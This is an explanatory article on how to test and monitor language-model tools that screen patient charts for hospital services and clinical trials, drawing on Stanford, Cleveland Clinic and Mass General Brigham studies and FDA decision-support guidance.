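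The same researchers compared an original and a revised prompt with McNemar's test, which considers only the cases that one prompt got right and the other got wrong. Suppose a revision corrects 15 errors and introduces 5. If the prompts were equally good, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. If the revision corrects 12 and introduces 8, that probability is about 50%, so the result is weak evidence that the revision is better.

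### Labeling the charts

Two reviewers should label each test case without seeing the tool's output or each other's answers, and a third can settle disagreements. Wang and colleagues instead had two attending physicians and a medical student review the charts for the 232 cases together and discuss them until they agreed. Discussion can produce good labels, but it leaves no record of how often the three would have disagreed on their own.

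With separate labels, testers can calculate Cohen's kappa:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two reviewers each call 10% of patients eligible, they would agree on 82% of patients by chance (0.1² + 0.9²). If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is only 0.44. A hospital that gets a result like this should clarify the rubric before it tests the tool, because much of the tool's apparent error could be disagreement about the criteria.

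The testers must also decide what the reviewers read. If reviewers see only the documents the model received, the comparison measures how well the model applies the rubric. Giving them the whole chart also tests whether the developers chose the right documents. For example, if a patient's heart failure is missing from the anesthesia note, Stanford's tool could agree with reviewers who read only what it received and disagree with those who read the whole chart. Labeling a sample both ways would show how many misses come from misapplying the rubric and how many from the choice of documents.

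### How the reference label shapes the score

Human labels contain errors, and a model can be more accurate than the people who supply them. Ghosh and colleagues describe a test of RECTIFIER, a screening system that retrieves passages from the chart for a language model to read. The system was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 89.1% for trained staff without a clinical license. If those staff had supplied the reference labels, some of RECTIFIER's correct answers would have counted as mistakes.

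An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Of 1,000 patients, 200 are eligible. The physicians who supply the reference labels choose 110 of those 200 and nobody else, so their sensitivity is 55%, the same as that of routine triage at Stanford. The table shows how two tools score against the physicians' labels.

| Tool | True sensitivity | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity | Measured positive predictive value |
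|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags all 200 eligible patients | 100% | 100% | 90% | 55% |
| Flags the same 110 as the physicians | 55% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The perfect tool gets the worse score, and the tool that repeats the physicians' oversights appears flawless.

Stanford's live figures have a further problem, because the hospitalists saw the tool's label before they answered. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, warn that measured accuracy can be too high when the people who set the reference labels know the test result. Seeing the tool's label can also improve the reference labels, for example when a quoted diagnosis reminds a hospitalist of something they had overlooked. Stanford could measure the effect by hiding the tool's label for a random sample of patients until the hospitalist has recorded a decision.

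### Checking patients the tool did not flag

Staff are more likely to review flagged patients than unflagged ones. If testers calculate accuracy from the reviewed cases alone, they will overestimate sensitivity and underestimate specificity. Statisticians call this partial verification bias.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Doctors biopsy 75 of the 100 people with abnormal scans and find cancer in 50. They biopsy only 40 of the 400 with normal scans and find cancer in 5. Among people who had a biopsy, the scan has a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 58%. Correcting for the missing biopsies changes the sensitivity to 57% and the specificity to 91%.

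To estimate how many eligible patients a tool misses, a screening team can draw a random sample of the patients it labeled Negative, mix them with flagged cases, and send them all to reviewers who don't know which are which. The sample needs to be large. If reviewers find no eligible patients among 300 Negatives, the true share could still be as high as about 1%, which would be about 46 of the 4,611 patients Stanford's tool labeled Negative.

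The results should include a table of the tool's labels against the reference labels. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, a 2025 review, notes that the STARD reporting guideline for diagnostic studies calls for such a table, but that many studies do not give enough figures to reconstruct one. The table should have separate rows for Affirmative, Maybe and Negative, plus counts of software failures and of cases with no reference label, so that readers can calculate accuracy figures themselves.

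### Correcting Stanford's figures

Stanford's study has a table of this kind, so its figures can be corrected for partial feedback. Hospitalists responded to 30% of Affirmative cases, 34% of Maybe cases and 13% of Negative cases. The correction assumes that, within each label, the cases with feedback are representative of those without it. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* (El Chamieh, Vielh and Chevret, 2022) applied the same method to a breast cancer test with "suspect" as a middle result.

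The sums multiply all the cases with a given label by the share that hospitalists confirmed.

| Label | All cases | Confirmed by hospitalists | Estimated eligible | Estimated ineligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 1,429 | 272 of 435 | 894 | 535 |
| Maybe | 153 | 12 of 52 | 35 | 118 |
| Negative | 4,611 | 19 of 590 | 148 | 4,463 |
| Total | 6,193 | 303 of 1,077 | 1,077 | 5,116 |

(The estimated number of eligible patients happens to equal the number of cases with feedback.)

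Corrected sensitivity is (894 + 35) / 1,077, or 86%, compared with the published 94%. Corrected specificity is 4,463 / 5,116, or 87%, compared with the published 74%. The tool therefore probably misses more eligible patients than the published figures indicate, and sends hospitalists a smaller share of the ineligible ones. The predictive values hardly change.

The estimate of 148 missed patients is based on 19 cases. Chance variation in those 19 cases alone means sensitivity could be anywhere from about 80% to 91%. Counting only the 11 misses that Stanford's reviewers considered real would give a sensitivity of 92%.

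The assumption that the feedback was representative could also be wrong. Hospitalists may have been more likely to respond to a Negative when they disagreed with it. If only 1% of the Negatives without feedback were eligible, sensitivity would be back at 94%. But if hospitalists mostly responded to the easy Negatives and 6% of the others were eligible, sensitivity would be 78%. The correction also treats the hospitalists' answers as right, so it doesn't account for the eligible patients they overlooked.

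### The Cleveland Clinic study

Cleveland Clinic tested a commercial system, Synapsis AI, on DepleTTR-CM, a trial of a treatment for transthyretin amyloid cardiomyopathy, a disease in which protein deposits stiffen the heart muscle. Martyn and colleagues published the results in the *Journal of Cardiac Failure* in March 2026. Cleveland Clinic has invested in the system's developer, Dyania Health, and may profit from its sale.

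According to Cleveland Clinic's *AI Can Reliably Unlock EHR Data to Determine Clinical Trial Eligibility*, a search for amyloid-related diagnosis codes first narrowed the records to 1,476 patients. The system then assessed 32 criteria, using coded fields alone for 10, a language model alone for 4 and both for 18. It labeled each criterion accept, reject, borderline or missing information.

The system found 46 matches. Four were complete, and the other 42 had one or two missing or borderline criteria. A study investigator reviewed all 46 and upheld 43. Physicians also reviewed a random sample of 200 rejected patients and agreed with 198 of the rejections.

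#### The 96% accuracy figure

The study's main result, an accuracy of 96.2%, is the share of individual questions answered correctly. The system answered 77 questions about each of 100 randomly chosen patients and got 7,409 of the 7,700 answers right. *AI Tool Adding Speed and Diversity to Cleveland Clinic Trials* (Borfitz, 2026) reports that external physicians provided the comparison. All 77 answers were right for only 12 of the patients, though many of the errors would not change a patient's eligibility.

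In a press release, *AI-Driven Chart Review Accurately Identifies Potential Rare Disease Trial Participants* (2026), Cleveland Clinic describes the system's justifications as "100% accurate and interpretable". In its longer account, the clinic claims only that reviewers could interpret all of them without going back to the chart. This narrower claim is more believable because the system gave 291 wrong answers, and the investigators blamed the language model for all three matches they rejected.

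#### What a 99% negative predictive value means

With 198 of 200 rejections upheld, the negative predictive value is 99%. Even at that rate, the system could have missed a substantial share of the eligible patients, because it rejected so many people. The clinic reports 1,446 rejections, although 1,476 minus 46 is 1,430. With either figure, if 1% of the rejected patients were eligible, the system missed about 14. Its sensitivity was then about 43 / (43 + 14), or 75%.

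That estimate depends on just two cases. The table shows how it would differ if the reviewers had found a different number of eligible patients in their sample of 200.

| Eligible patients in the sample | Estimated missed among 1,430 | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 7 | 86% |
| 2 | 14 | 75% |
| 3 | 21 | 67% |
| 4 | 29 | 60% |

The 95% confidence interval for 2 in 200 is about 0.1% to 3.6%, so sensitivity could be roughly 46% to 96%. Cronin and Vickers consider the standard correction inadequate when so few cases are missed. They re-examined a published study of a cervical cancer test in which the corrected sensitivity was 100%, but a single missed case would have lowered it to 70%.

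With so few eligible patients, a tool that rejected all 1,476 would have had a negative predictive value of about 96%. *INSIGHT Model*, a 2026 study of a different screening tool for the same disease, reports a negative predictive value of 99.6% among 100,290 patients with heart failure, but the tool's sensitivity was 77.5%, so it missed more than a fifth of the suspected cases.

#### Patients outside the calculation

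The 75% applies only to patients with an amyloid-related diagnosis code. Martyn told Borfitz that the disease often goes unrecognized in older adults with heart failure, and these patients may have no code for it. Filtering by code saves computing time, but it makes the whole process less sensitive than the language model step alone, by an unknown amount.

The positive predictive value also depends on what counts as a success. Counting all 43 upheld matches out of 46 gives 93%. Investigators deferred some borderline patients and excluded others for reasons outside the protocol. Counting only the 30 they could recruit immediately gives 65%, which is the figure a coordinator needs when planning a week's phone calls.

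Routine screening had found 14 patients in the previous 90 days, and only one of the 30 was among them. Cleveland Clinic did not explain in its accounts how the system labeled the other 13. Ten patients had already consented to join the trial, so the system may have excluded them by design. Running a tool on patients who have already enrolled is an easy way to check its sensitivity, provided the tool is given only their records from before enrollment.

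The system was still useful, since seven of the patients it found enrolled before the site closed recruitment, having passed its goal of 16. A tool that misses a quarter of eligible patients can help a trial fill its places, but a hospital service that wants to reach everyone who qualifies needs higher sensitivity.

### Counting Maybe as a flag or not

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated from yes-or-no answers, so testers have to decide how to count a label that falls between the two. The table shows the results of five ways of doing this with Stanford's corrected counts.

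| Treatment of Maybe | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as a flag | 86% | 87% |
| Counts as no flag | 83% | 90% |
| Left out | 86% | 89% |
| Always counts as wrong | 83% | 87% |
| Always counts as right | 86% | 90% |

The choice of which results count as flags matters little at Stanford, because the tool rarely returns "Maybe". In Cleveland, counting only the four complete matches as flags would cut the estimated sensitivity from 75% to 7%, because nearly all the eligible patients were in the middle categories. Their charts seldom had enough information to settle all 32 criteria.

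In El Chamieh and colleagues' study of 1,820 breast tumors, 154 had a "suspect" result, the middle label. Before any correction for partial checking, sensitivity was 85% when the researchers counted every suspect result as wrong and 97% when they left those results out. Leaving out the middle label usually makes a tool look better because it removes the hardest cases.

A Maybe should count as a flag if staff review every one and as a Negative if they review none. Review is optional at Stanford, so the figure for actual use lies between the first two rows of the table, depending on how many Maybes the hospitalists review.

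Partial feedback can also make a Maybe seem to lower the chance that a patient is eligible, when it slightly raises it. Hospitalists confirmed 23% of the Maybes they answered on, while only about 17% of all the patients on the schedule were eligible after the correction. A Maybe seems to lower the chance only if the 23% is compared with the 28% that hospitalists confirmed across all the cases with feedback.

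### Weighing missed patients against wasted reviews

A hospital can decide which labels to review by comparing two costs. If a share *p* of the patients with a label are eligible, *M* is the cost of missing one of them and *W* is the cost of a wasted review, then reviewing that label is worthwhile when:

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *W*

Reviewing the charts with a given label is worthwhile only if missing an eligible patient would be worse than doing the wasted reviews needed to find one. The feedback and review counts give the number of wasted reviews per patient found for each label.

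| Group | Eligible | Ineligible | Wasted reviews per eligible patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, Affirmative | 272 | 163 | 0.6 |
| Stanford, Maybe | 12 | 40 | 3.3 |
| Stanford, Negative | 19 | 571 | 30 |
| Cleveland, rejected | 2 | 198 | 99 |

If a hospital considers a missed patient ten times as bad as a wasted review, it makes sense to read the Maybes and skip the Negatives. Reading every Negative makes sense only if the hospital considers a missed patient more than 30 times as bad. For surgical co-management, how much worse a missed patient is depends partly on how reliably surgeons call a hospitalist when a patient gets worse.

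Reading every rejected chart in Cleveland would be hard to justify. Rosenthal and colleagues reported that manual review took 20 minutes a chart. At that rate, staff would need about 33 hours to find each additional eligible patient. Morrison and colleagues cite a cost of $129 to $336 per enrolled patient for manual matching, which would cover far less than 33 hours of a coordinator's time. Staff could instead read only the charts of patients whom the system rejected on a single criterion, since one wrong answer is enough to exclude an eligible patient.

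### Testing for differences between patient groups

A tool with an overall sensitivity of 90% may be much less sensitive for patients who speak another language or have just moved to the area. Ghosh and colleagues found that studies of trial matching had done little or nothing to measure bias in model predictions. *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries* (2026) recommends comparing patients by age, sex, ethnicity, deprivation, preferred language, disability, care-home residence and location. Its researchers could not make these comparisons because the data controllers did not let them link documents to patients. A hospital testing its own tool should arrange access to that linkage at the start.

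Testers should compare sensitivity and specificity between groups, because predictive values will differ if eligibility is more common in one group. Each group also needs enough eligible patients to give a precise estimate of sensitivity. If a tool finds 18 of 20 eligible patients in a group, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is 68% to 99%. If it finds 180 of 200, the interval is 85% to 94%. A random sample of the whole hospital will contain few people from small groups, so the team may have to draw extra charts for them.

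Recent results on accuracy across patient groups come from related tasks and are mixed. *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* (2026) tested Llama models on clinical notes. The largest had a precision of 0.95 for both men and women. A much smaller one had an F1 score of 0.89 for Black patients and 0.83 for Asian patients. One of the study's datasets included only one Asian patient and two Black patients, so readers can learn almost nothing from it about how accuracy varies by race.

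*Graph augmented transformers improve chemotherapy toxicity symptom extraction from clinical notes* (2026) found that its model, which was specially trained rather than prompted, had a higher F1 score for Hispanic patients (0.82) than for non-Hispanic patients (0.64). The researchers compared nine kinds of groups. Nine independent comparisons would have about a 37% chance of producing at least one significant difference even if the model worked equally well for everyone. A hospital should choose its most important comparisons in advance and check any surprising result on new charts.

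Filters based on codes need the same test as the language model. In *Detecting Pediatric Emergency Service Use for Suicide and Self-Harm* (2026), detection from coded fields alone had an AUC of 0.90 for girls and 0.82 for boys. For Hispanic boys aged 6 to 12, it was 0.68. A screening tool that starts with a search for diagnosis codes could miss more patients in some groups than in others before the model reads any notes.

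Of the 30 patients Cleveland Clinic's system found, 11 (36.6%) were Black, compared with 1 of the 14 (7.1%) found by routine screening. Only 60% of the system's patients already had a heart failure specialist, compared with 92.8% of the routine group. These figures suggest that the system reached patients whom the usual referral routes miss, but with so few patients, the racial difference could be due to chance. The figures also don't show whether the system missed Black patients more often than white ones. Checking that would require the race of the eligible patients it rejected, and the sample contained only two of them.

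A screening tool is hardest to test on patients with sparse records. If a chart never mentions a patient's heart failure, the tool will answer Negative and a reviewer reading the same chart will agree, so the miss will count as a correct answer. The reference label for these patients has to come from another source, such as an interview, records from another hospital or diagnoses made later in the stay.

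*Graph augmented transformers* found no significant difference by number of notes, with F1 scores of 0.68 for patients with one note and 0.67 for those with two. This is mildly reassuring about how the model reads short records, but it does not show whether the records were complete. A hospital can test the effect of missing notes by taking eligible patients with full charts, removing all but one or two notes and running the tool again. The share whose label changes to Negative estimates the proportion of similar patients the tool would miss if their charts had only one or two notes.

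## Human review and monitoring after launch

Once a hospital starts using a screening tool, the labels largely determine which charts people open. The hospital has to decide who reads each label and how closely. It also needs a way to notice when the tool gets worse, because the notes, the criteria and the model all change over time.

### Who reads which label

The table suggests one way to divide the work. No hospital has tested it in this form.

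| Label | Reviewer | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | The clinician or coordinator who would act on the label | The quoted evidence, then anything the tool had no access to, such as where the patient will go after surgery |
| Maybe, borderline case | A clinician from the service or trial | Whether this patient would benefit or qualify |
| Maybe, missing information | A nurse or coordinator | The missing fact, first in the rest of the chart and then by asking the investigator, as TrialTriage does |
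| Negative | For a random sample, a reviewer who does not know the label | The whole chart |

Stanford's hospitalists see all the surgical patients on one list, so they can overrule a Negative result, although they gave feedback on only 17% of cases. Stanford's tool for finding infections after surgery relies on trained reviewers to reject many false alarms. Shah and colleagues set a target of confirming an infection in 10% of flagged patients, or nine false alarms for each infection found. A hospital may accept that many false alarms when it wants to count every infection.

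If nobody reads the charts the tool did not flag, the hospital cannot tell when the tool starts missing more eligible patients. Clinicians' agreement with flags measures only the positive predictive value, which can rise while sensitivity falls. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients are eligible, and the tool flags 340 patients, including 180 of the eligible ones. After a change of model, it flags only 130 patients, including 90 of the eligible ones. Agreement with its flags rises from 53% to 69%, but its sensitivity falls from 90% to 45%.

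Leaving a tool's negative results unreviewed can also make later tests less useful. Shah and colleagues add clinicians' verdicts to each tool's test cases. If most verdicts concern flagged patients, the test set fills up with patients the tool already finds and becomes worse at showing which patients the tool misses.

A hospital service can catch some misses with little effort by comparing the tool's Negatives with later referrals. If surgeons call a hospitalist for a patient whom the tool labeled Negative, someone can check whether the qualifying condition was already in the chart. This won't find patients whom everyone overlooked, so the service still needs to review a random sample of Negatives.

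### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's suggestions. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Faruq and Deoras (2026) distinguish errors of commission, where someone follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, where someone fails to act because nothing prompted them. In chart screening, a reviewer makes an error of commission by accepting an Affirmative that the chart does not support. A reviewer makes an error of omission by skipping an eligible patient because the label is Negative. This error is harder to prevent because the reviewer may never open the chart.

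The best evidence from chart review comes from *Human-AI teaming to improve accuracy and efficiency*, a randomized study of screening for cancer trials published in *Nature Communications* in 2026. It compared staff alone, an AI system alone, and staff working with the AI system. An earlier interim report, *Human-AI teams to improve accuracy and timeliness of oncology trial prescreening*, describes 13 common eligibility criteria and a design meant mainly to test whether AI saved time.

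Saram Consulting's *Four Points of Accuracy, Fifty Points of Marketing* (2026) describes a study of 355 patients with lung or colorectal cancer. Staff had a chart-level accuracy of 76.1% with AI assistance and 71.5% without it. The AI system alone was less accurate than the staff, according to Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials*.

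Accuracy rose on average, but the effect of AI assistance varied widely between criteria. Parikh, one of the study's leaders, reports in *How Human-AI Teams Can Transform Clinical Trial Eligibility* that assistance raised accuracy on tumor biomarkers from 81% to 91% but lowered it on ECOG performance status, a score for how well a patient manages everyday activities. Where the AI system was badly wrong, staff who used it did worse than staff without it, which Parikh attributes to automation bias.

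On some criteria, staff also made the opposite mistake of doubting the AI system when it was right, and the combination did worse than the AI system alone. Telling reviewers to be more skeptical could therefore reduce one kind of error and increase the other. A more promising but apparently untested approach is to show the AI system's answer only for criteria on which it has proved more accurate than staff.

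Reviewers spent about 37 minutes on a chart with or without AI assistance. Parikh suggests that staff spent less time looking for information and more time checking the AI system's work, which may have limited over-reliance. If so, a hospital that wants careful checking can't expect to save much time. Rosenthal and colleagues reported a time of 43 seconds for a form that AI had already filled in, which leaves little time to reread a chart.

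The study used old records, so it measured accuracy, not enrollment. Parikh estimates that the improvement could let a busy cancer center screen 10 to 20 more patients each week, but Saram Consulting found no such figure in the paper. Mendel.ai, a clinical AI company, funded the work but had no role in the design or analysis, according to Winship Cancer Institute.

### The randomized trial of RECTIFIER

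Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Massachusetts, have tested AI-assisted screening on a trial that was recruiting patients. They had first checked the accuracy of their tool, RECTIFIER, on past records for a heart failure trial. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* (Aggarwal and Bhatt, 2026) reports that in this 2024 study, RECTIFIER's accuracy across 13 criteria ranged from 97.9% to 100%, compared with 91.7% to 100% for trained staff.

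In determining overall eligibility, RECTIFIER had a sensitivity of 92.3%, compared with 90.1% for the staff. Its specificity was 93.9%, compared with 83.6% for the staff, so its main advantage was that it wrongly accepted fewer patients. It cost about 11 cents per patient.

The randomized trial followed as a research letter in *JAMA* in February 2025. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds*, the researchers randomly assigned 4,476 patients to manual or AI-assisted screening for COPILOT-HF, a trial of ways to get heart failure patients onto the best available treatment. In the AI-assisted group, RECTIFIER screened the charts and staff briefly reviewed those it marked as eligible. In the manual group, staff did all the screening. Screening ran for the same fixed period in both groups.

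Patient navigators then phoned the eligible patients and invited them to join, without knowing which method had identified them. The table shows the results, with eligibility rates from *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* in the Journal for Clinical Studies.

| Result | AI-assisted | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Patients found eligible | 458 (20.4%) | 284 (12.7%) |
| Patients enrolled | 35 | 19 |
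| Enrolled, as a share of those found eligible | 7.6% | 6.7% |

Random assignment should have put about the same share of truly eligible patients in each group. The extra 174 patients must therefore be people whom manual screeners missed or did not reach in time, or people whom the AI-assisted process accepted too readily. The counts alone don't show how many patients fall into each category. But patients found with AI were at least as likely to enroll as those found manually, which suggests most were real candidates.

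The enrollment rate was about 1.8 times as high with AI, but the difference was only 16 people. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 1.05 to 3.2, so AI could raise enrollment only slightly or about triple it. Ozan Unlu, the lead author, said the tool could almost halve the time needed to fill a trial. That is possible, but the evidence comes from one trial in one hospital system.

The researchers found no significant differences by race, gender or ethnicity between the patients enrolled through each method, but with 54 people in total, they could have detected only a very large difference. Three of the investigators, including Unlu, reported owning shares in AIwithCare.

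Staff reviewed only the charts that RECTIFIER accepted, so the trial does not show how many eligible patients the tool rejected. It does show that screening with the tool can find more patients than manual screening, even if nobody reads the charts it rejects. That may be enough for a study with a fixed number of places to fill.

### Whether better matching raises enrollment

Some oncologists doubt that finding more eligible patients will help much. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Why AI-Based Clinical Trial Matching Has Yet to Solve the Problem* (2026), Charles Jiang of UT Southwestern Medical Center estimates that matching gets a hospital about 20% of the way. After a match, the oncologist still has to find out whether the trial has places, whom to call, which biopsies it requires and how long the patient must be off other treatment. Community physicians do this work unpaid, and it takes time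 away from other patients.

The Dana-Farber Cancer Institute's matching tool often picked out patients who did not need a new treatment yet, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence-Detected Cancer Progression* (2025). In a 2024 study by Kehl and colleagues, nurse navigators reviewed possible matches and contacted the oncologists of 74 patients. Ten patients had a consultation about a trial, and five enrolled. When the navigators decided against contacting an oncologist, common reasons were that the patient was staying on their current treatment (21%), that the trial had no places (14%) or that the patient was ineligible (12%).

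The RECTIFIER results are the best evidence against Jiang's argument, because the researchers changed only the screening and more patients enrolled. But COPILOT-HF already had navigators whose job was to phone every eligible patient, which is the kind of follow-up Jiang says most practices lack. The trial therefore shows that better matching raises enrollment when staff are ready to act on the matches, but it did not test matching without such staff.

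Even with navigators, more than 92% of the eligible patients in each group did not enroll. If 12% of the manual group's candidates had joined instead of 7%, the group would have reached 35 enrollments without finding more patients. A hospital that already has more matches than its staff can follow up would probably gain more from hiring a navigator than from buying a better model.

### How Stanford monitors its tools

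Shah and colleagues monitor seven automated tools on Stanford's ChatEHR platform, including SCM Navigator. The team tracks whether the software runs properly, whether its answers are right, and whether anyone acts on them.

The platform logs the time, amount of text and any error code for every request. It logged few errors over more than 7,500 jobs. But a job can finish without an error and still give a wrong label, for example if the anesthesia note was blank. The team therefore periodically re-extracts the records of some test patients and compares them with the saved originals. A mismatch can reveal that the software has stopped retrieving a document or that the hospital has changed how it stores one.

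To check the tool's answers, the team records whether clinicians agree and what errors they report. It also keeps a test set for each tool, with labels that clinicians have settled, and reruns it whenever a vendor updates or withdraws the model. The results help the team decide which model to use next. It would be wise to rerun the test on a fixed schedule as well, because Simpson and colleagues saw a model's answers change within weeks under the same name.

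The table shows results for three tools that screen patients for hospital services.

| Tool | Clinician feedback that was positive | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Inpatient hospice | 81% | 20% of confirmed patients received a referral |
| Surgical co-management | 77.9% | The service saw 50% of confirmed patients |
| Transfer to a unit for the less acutely ill | Not available | About 1,700 transfers a year |

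The hospice figures are less contradictory than they look because feedback counted as positive if the clinician agreed that the patient was suitable for a hospice consultation or might become so. A patient who might need hospice in a month would count as a success for the tool even without a referral now. Some patients or families may also have declined. Shah and colleagues estimate that the tool saves about 6,570 hours a year, or 18 hours a day, but they had trouble putting a value on its effects because Stanford has no dedicated hospice unit.

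By contrast, Stanford has a revenue estimate for the transfer tool but no accuracy figure from routine use, because the team launched it before collecting feedback consistently. Stanford credits the tool with adding at least $2.4 million a year in revenue, since each transfer frees a bed for a sicker patient. The number of transfers doesn't show whether the tool overlooked suitable patients or suggested moving patients who were too ill.

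### What else changes after launch

A tool's results can shift even when its model and prompt stay the same. The table gives invented examples of common changes, plus a change of model for comparison, and the signals that would reveal them.

| What changes | Example | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Note template | Anesthesiologists start recording heart disease in a new form that the tool does not collect | Negatives rise in every surgical specialty at once, and more explanations mention missing information |
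| Criteria | A trial amendment shortens the required gap since the last cancer treatment | Reviewers give reasons that do not appear in the rubric, and the rubric is older than the current protocol |
| Staffing | New hospitalists prefer to see only the sickest patients, or the service is short of people | The share of patients flagged stays steady, but confirmations fall for some reviewers or more confirmed patients go unseen |
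| Case mix | A new spine program attracts older patients | The share flagged rises in one specialty, and reviewers still agree with most flags |
| Model | The vendor updates the model | Answers change on the fixed test set although the records are identical |

Re-extracting old records may miss a new note template, because the template affects only notes written after the change. Catching it requires regularly adding recent patients to the test set.

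Trial criteria need especially close monitoring because, as Jiang points out, amendments change eligibility while a trial is running, and parts of a trial open and close. A tool that applies outdated criteria will send staff the wrong patients, even if it applies them perfectly. The simplest precaution is to store the protocol's version number with every label, so that staff can find and rescreen the affected patients after an amendment.

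Some of these signals are slow to appear because the numbers are small. SCM Navigator labeled about 240 patients a week and flagged 26% of them. By chance alone, the share flagged could range from 20% to 31% in a given week, or from 23% to 28% in a month. A broken template that halved the number of flags would be obvious within a week, but a change that affected only patients with dementia could go unnoticed for much longer.

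Clinicians' feedback is even slower. Stanford's hospitalists responded to about 72 Affirmative labels a month and confirmed 63% of them. By chance, that figure could fall anywhere between 51% and 74% in any one month. A rise in agreement could mean that the tool has improved or that reviewers have stopped checking its labels. Hiding the label from reviewers in a sample of cases, as in testing, would help tell the two apart.

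### US rules on clinical decision support

The FDA regulates some medical software as a device, but a 2016 law excludes certain tools that help clinicians make decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on that exclusion. The guidance itself is not legally binding, though the law it interprets is. Software falls outside the definition of a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

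- It does not analyze medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or discharge summary.
- It gives a health care professional recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It lets that professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

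Faruq and Deoras give no example of a tool that screens charts for a trial or a hospital service, so applying the guidance to one takes some interpretation. The closest non-device example they give is software that checks whether a patient belongs to the group for which the FDA has approved a particular chemotherapy drug. Software that assigns a patient with chronic back pain to a single recommended care pathway doesn't strictly meet the third condition, because it gives one specific recommendation instead of a set of options. But the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements on such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

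SCM Navigator resembles the back-pain example because it gives a hospitalist a single label the day before an operation. It would probably qualify for the exclusion or for the FDA's lenient treatment, but this is an inference, not an FDA decision. Urgency could change that. Faruq and Deoras count software as a device if it indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major center, because that decision is specific and time-critical.

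Trial screening fits the conditions less well. A research coordinator may not be a health care professional, and a list of people to phone about a study is not clearly a recommendation about treatment. The law separately excludes software for administrative support of a health care facility, which might cover some bed-management tools. The case for this exclusion is weaker if the software also judges whether a patient is well enough to move.

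The fourth condition affects what the output should show. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the FDA recommends telling the clinician what is unknown about the patient, including missing or corrupted input data. A hospitalist can check an Affirmative label that comes with a quote from the chart, but has nothing to check when the output is only the word Negative, particularly if the anesthesia note failed to load and nothing on the screen shows that.
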